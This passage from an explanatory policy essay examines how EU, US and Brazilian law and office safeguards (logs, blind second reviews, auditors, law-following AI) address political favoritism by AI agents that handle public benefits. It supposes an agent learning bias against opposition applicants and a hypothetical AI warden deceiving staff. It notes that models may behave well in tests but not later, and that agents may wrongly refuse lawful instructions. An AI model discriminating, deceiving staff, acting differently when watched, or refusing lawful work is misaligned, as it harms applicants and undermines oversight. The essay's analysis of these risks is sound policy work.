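These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports that public authorities already using a system by then generally have until August 2, 2030. A town that buys an agent in early 2027 could therefore hold a local election before the duties apply to it.

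Some tools that could enable favoritism fall outside the high-risk category. In examples from the European Commission, a system that flags applications for fraud checks is high-risk, but one that only assigns files to caseworkers is not. A town could send opposition supporters' files to its strictest caseworker without using a high-risk system. Tools that summarize an applicant's interview or medical reports are exempt if the caseworker can check the summary against the source. A caseworker with 60 files may not check, and so may miss that a summary left out an applicant's broken boiler. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a summarizer that also estimated applicants' politics would lose it.

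Annex III also covers software that ranks emergency calls, including calls to the police, and several tools for assessing individual suspects or victims. It does not mention software that only decides which neighborhoods officers patrol, although a government could withhold protection that way.

### Political opinions as protected data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already forbids organizations to process data that reveal political opinions, unless they have explicit consent or another exception applies, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that this includes data from which an opinion can be deduced. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* gives the example of a donation to a party and says it is unclear exactly which data qualify.

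A statistical guess about someone's political interests can count as personal data, as an Austrian case shows. The Austrian postal company estimated how likely about 2.2 million people were to be interested in advertising from particular parties, and sold some of the results. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes a dispute of nearly seven years that reduced the fine from €18 million to €13 million but left the main finding in place. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), noted that the company had wrongly concluded that the estimates weren't personal data and so had never asked whether they were sensitive, but still found it grossly negligent. A benefits office could easily make the same mistake about a column labeled "expected cooperation".

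Austrian law exempts public authorities from GDPR fines, so a town hall would risk less than the postal company. The data protection authority could order the town to stop, but the mayor would not have to justify a €13 million fine to voters.

The rules on sensitive data also create a problem for auditors, who need to know people's politics to find political bias. The 2026 amendments help by permitting the use of personal data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, with strict safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A separate reform of the GDPR was moving more slowly. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from EU governments had dropped proposed changes to the article on fully automated decisions.

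### American limits on political favoritism

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has older rules against political favoritism. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people use their First Amendment rights, which include speech, assembly and petitioning the government. It allows such records when a statute or the person authorizes them, or when they are part of authorized law enforcement. FEMA's notes about political signs violated the act, but the act does not bind states or towns.

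Congress passed the Hatch Act in 1939 after accusations that officials had used relief jobs to win votes. It bars federal employees, and state and local employees who work mainly on federally funded programs, from using their official authority to affect an election. A related law makes it a crime to promise a federally funded benefit as a reward for political support. This comes close to banning clientelism, but prosecutors have to prove that someone made the promise.

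The Supreme Court has restricted patronage in three main cases. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), which arose after a new Democratic sheriff dismissed Republican employees, the Court ruled that officials generally can't fire people for supporting another party. *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) allowed an exception only where party membership is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the protection to hiring, promotion and transfers. These cases concern jobs, but they draw on a broader principle that government may not deny someone a benefit because of their beliefs. A plaintiff usually has to show that politics motivated the decision.

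The White House has also made rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from its budget office gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, including systems that control access to benefits. The standards include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. An executive order that July required agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. A model that describes both parties fairly could still ask one party's supporters for more documents. Neither policy covers an agent that a town buys for itself.

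### Limits on benefits in an election year

Brazil's election law forbids governments to hand out free goods, money or benefits in an election year, except in emergencies or through programs already authorized by law and funded the year before. In July 2022, less than three months before a presidential election, Congress amended the constitution to declare a state of emergency and raised the main cash benefit from 400 to 600 reais a month. A ban with an emergency exception therefore also needs strict limits on declaring an emergency.

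An AI agent could get around the rule even without an emergency, because the rule lets existing programs continue. The agent could approve more borderline claims in September without the government starting a new benefit. A rule designed for AI could freeze the agent's model and instructions for the months before an election and let an outside body approve urgent changes. The freeze would delay ordinary corrections and preserve any existing favoritism.

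### An agent that guesses

Suppose the town's agent recommends which applicants should get emergency grants and cannot see their party membership. It has learned from past decisions to treat applicants as doubtful if they live in a certain neighborhood, call the town hall "the regime" and have complained about parking fines. Most of these applicants support the opposition. The agent requires two extra documents from each of them, and many give up.

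| Rule | Why it might apply | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An inferred political opinion is sensitive data | The agent may never record a guess about politics |
| AI Act, social scoring | The agent uses years of unrelated complaints to treat people worse | The case is weaker if it uses only the current letter |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | It recommends who gets a public benefit | The duties don't apply yet |
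| Privacy Act | Complaining to the government is a First Amendment right | The act binds only federal agencies |
| Hatch Act | Opposition supporters lose a benefit | No employee tried to affect an election |
| Patronage cases | A town may not punish people for their beliefs | Perhaps nobody intended to |

The social scoring ban fits this case best, because it covers inferred characteristics and doesn't require intent to discriminate politically. The GDPR result is less certain, because a model can encode a writer's party internally without naming it, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that encoding as a political opinion. A broad reading of the rule would be impractical, because offices could hardly process any application if every address that suggests someone's politics were sensitive data.

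American applicants would also have trouble deciding whom to sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI prison warden that tricks staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The main federal civil rights statute allows suits against a "person" who violates someone's rights, but an AI agent isn't a person under the statute, and the state in this example is immune. Towns don't have that immunity, so an applicant could sue the town, but would have to show that a town policy caused the violation.

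A paired test would help such an applicant. Before the test, officials can truthfully say that they didn't know about the pattern. If they keep using the agent after seeing the results, they can no longer truthfully say so, and a court may be more willing to infer that they wanted the outcome.

### Controlling what the agent sees

Legal action usually comes after applicants have lost their grants, but an office can prevent some favoritism by keeping political information away from the agent. Party registers, petitions and old complaints should sit in separate systems that the agent can't search, and an outside body should hold any data needed for audits. This separation is cheap to set up when the office buys the system and expensive after it has linked the databases. It can also hurt applicants, because an agent that can't see complaints may repeat an error that someone has already reported.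 The agent would also still see applicants' addresses and what they write, which may reveal their politics.

To limit how a letter's wording affects the decision, the office can use two models. One reads the letter and fills in a form with facts such as income, rent and the state of the boiler. The other receives only the form and recommends a decision, so praise or abuse of the mayor can't influence it directly. But the first model still reads the whole letter and could describe opponents' hardship less fully, so staff would have to check a sample of forms against the letters. The form also needs a way to record income that someone lost for political reasons without recording their politics.

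### Logs and second decisions

A useful log records the agent's exact instructions, the model version, the records it opened, its recommendation and the final decision. It also names whoever changed the instructions or overruled the agent. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The office should send copies of the log outside the office every day, since otherwise someone could alter an entry and recompute all the codes after it.

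Logs can expose orders, but they are poor at exposing learned favoritism because an agent's bias against a neighborhood won't be recorded as an entry. They also contain details of citizens' private troubles, which hackers or a future mayor could misuse. Rerunning old cases requires the old model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in *Algorithmic Government*, recommend contracts that give governments the right to inspect AI systems and move them to another supplier. A small town may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

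An office can catch problems that don't appear in its logs by drawing files at random for a second decision by caseworkers who haven't seen the agent's recommendation. Henderson and Scrimgeour propose a similar check for important decisions generally, with staff recording their own judgment before they see the AI's.

Suppose the agent is harsher than the second reviewer on 10 percent of opponents' files and 4 percent of supporters' files. By the formula given earlier for paired tests, the office would need about 280 files from each group to detect the gap reliably. At half an hour per file, the review would take 280 hours, or seven weeks of one person's work. A city could staff this, but a village would find it hard. The method also assumes that the reviewers are fair. If they share the agent's bias, perhaps because it was trained on their old decisions, their judgments will match the agent's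 and the test will not detect the bias.

### Appeals and independent auditors

Appeals to a human help individual applicants but are a poor measure of fairness. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 supporters and 200 opponents. Half of the supporters appeal, but only a quarter of the opponents do, because they expect to lose. The office receives 50 appeals from each side, so its figures look balanced. Even if every appeal succeeds, 50 supporters and 150 opponents remain wrongly refused. The office could automatically send a random share of refusals to human review, so that reviews don't depend only on who appeals.

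Appeals also require people who can still do the work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that governments that rely on AI may lose the expertise needed to take a task back. In their British survey experiment, descriptions of efficient AI services raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. An office that dismisses its caseworkers to save money may be unable to handle difficult appeals.

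An AI service agent needs an auditor who is independent of the mayor, with a fixed term, a separate budget and direct access to the logs and the live agent. Legal protection for auditors can still fail. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. But auditors who can't be removed may be lazy or partisan themselves. Splitting the appointments between the government and the opposition, and publishing the audit methods, would reduce that risk but slow decisions.

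### Publishing criteria without inviting fraud

Citizens can't challenge criteria they don't know, but publishing the criteria can help people manipulate the results. After Colombian officials learned the formula for SISBEN poverty scores, scores began to cluster just below the cutoff. The risk is smaller for criteria that are hard to fake. An office can safely publish an income limit if it checks wages with employers. But if it publishes that its agent gives weight to a phrase such as "I take full responsibility", applicants will soon copy the phrase into their letters. It is usually better to stop rewarding the phrase, because people with good advisers will learn about it even if the office doesn't publish it.

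Some secrecy is still reasonable. The office can publish what qualifies someone for a benefit while withholding which files it will check and which patterns suggest forgery. The auditor must see the secret part too, because the office could hide a list of opposition neighborhoods among its "fraud indicators."

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another proposal is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent loyal only to its employer would lack the reasons a human official has to refuse them, such as fear of prison or lawsuits. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes government roles to refuse illegal actions, and to bar agents that don't reliably do so from certain jobs.

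This could work well against a crude order. If the mayor's staff wrote "approve party members first", a law-following agent should refuse, much as some FEMA workers objected when their supervisor told them to skip homes. It would do less against an order to "apply extra checks in districts 4 and 7", which may be lawful fraud prevention or punishment for how those districts voted. To tell which, the agent might need the history of fraud cases and election results, but giving it election results would undo the separation of political data. The proposal also doesn't help when the agent learned the favoritism, since there is no order to refuse, or when the law allows it.

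An agent may also refuse lawful instructions by mistake. Suppose an office gives its agent 1,000 instructions a year, two of them unlawful. If the agent refuses both and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the lawful ones, it will refuse about 12 instructions, 10 of them lawful. Staff would soon learn to ignore its refusals. A refusal should therefore pause the instruction and send it to an outside reviewer for a quick decision.

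*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds the legal side of the law-following AI proposal more workable than the technical side. The technical worry is that an agent may obey the law during evaluation and break it later. Since current models often infer that they may be in a test, good behavior in a test does not prove that an agent will refuse a mayor's unlawful request.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Organizations that use Claude can restrict what it does but may not turn it against the people it serves, for example through illegal discrimination. Claude should also tell people what it can't help them with, so that they can look elsewhere. At a benefits office, this last rule could matter most because it would make it harder to neglect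 applicants without their noticing.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of whoever deploys the model. They tell models not to act illegally and rule out using them for targeted exclusion or to erode participation in civic life. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but training may not fully achieve this. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialized models. A government that wants an obedient agent can retrain an open model, so these rules may be weakest where citizens most need them.

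Where the rules do work, they can give power over public services to AI company executives, who may be in another country and whom voters can't remove as they could a mayor. If a company's model refuses to enforce a strict but lawful limit on benefits, the company has in effect overruled an elected government. A company that wants government contracts could also make its models less likely to refuse officials' requests.

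O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by making the law, rather than a company's values, the standard. A legislature would impose the duty and courts would settle what it means. But no court can rule in the seconds before an agent acts, so the developer's training determines how the agent interprets an unclear statute.

The objection is much weaker if a refusal only hands the task back to a person. A caseworker who thinks the order is lawful can carry it out and sign for it, and the log will show who did. The company then has no veto, and the person responsible for the decision is someone a court can punish. This works only while the office still employs caseworkers who know how to do the job. Without them, no one can overrule the model, whether it refuses an order or carries it out.
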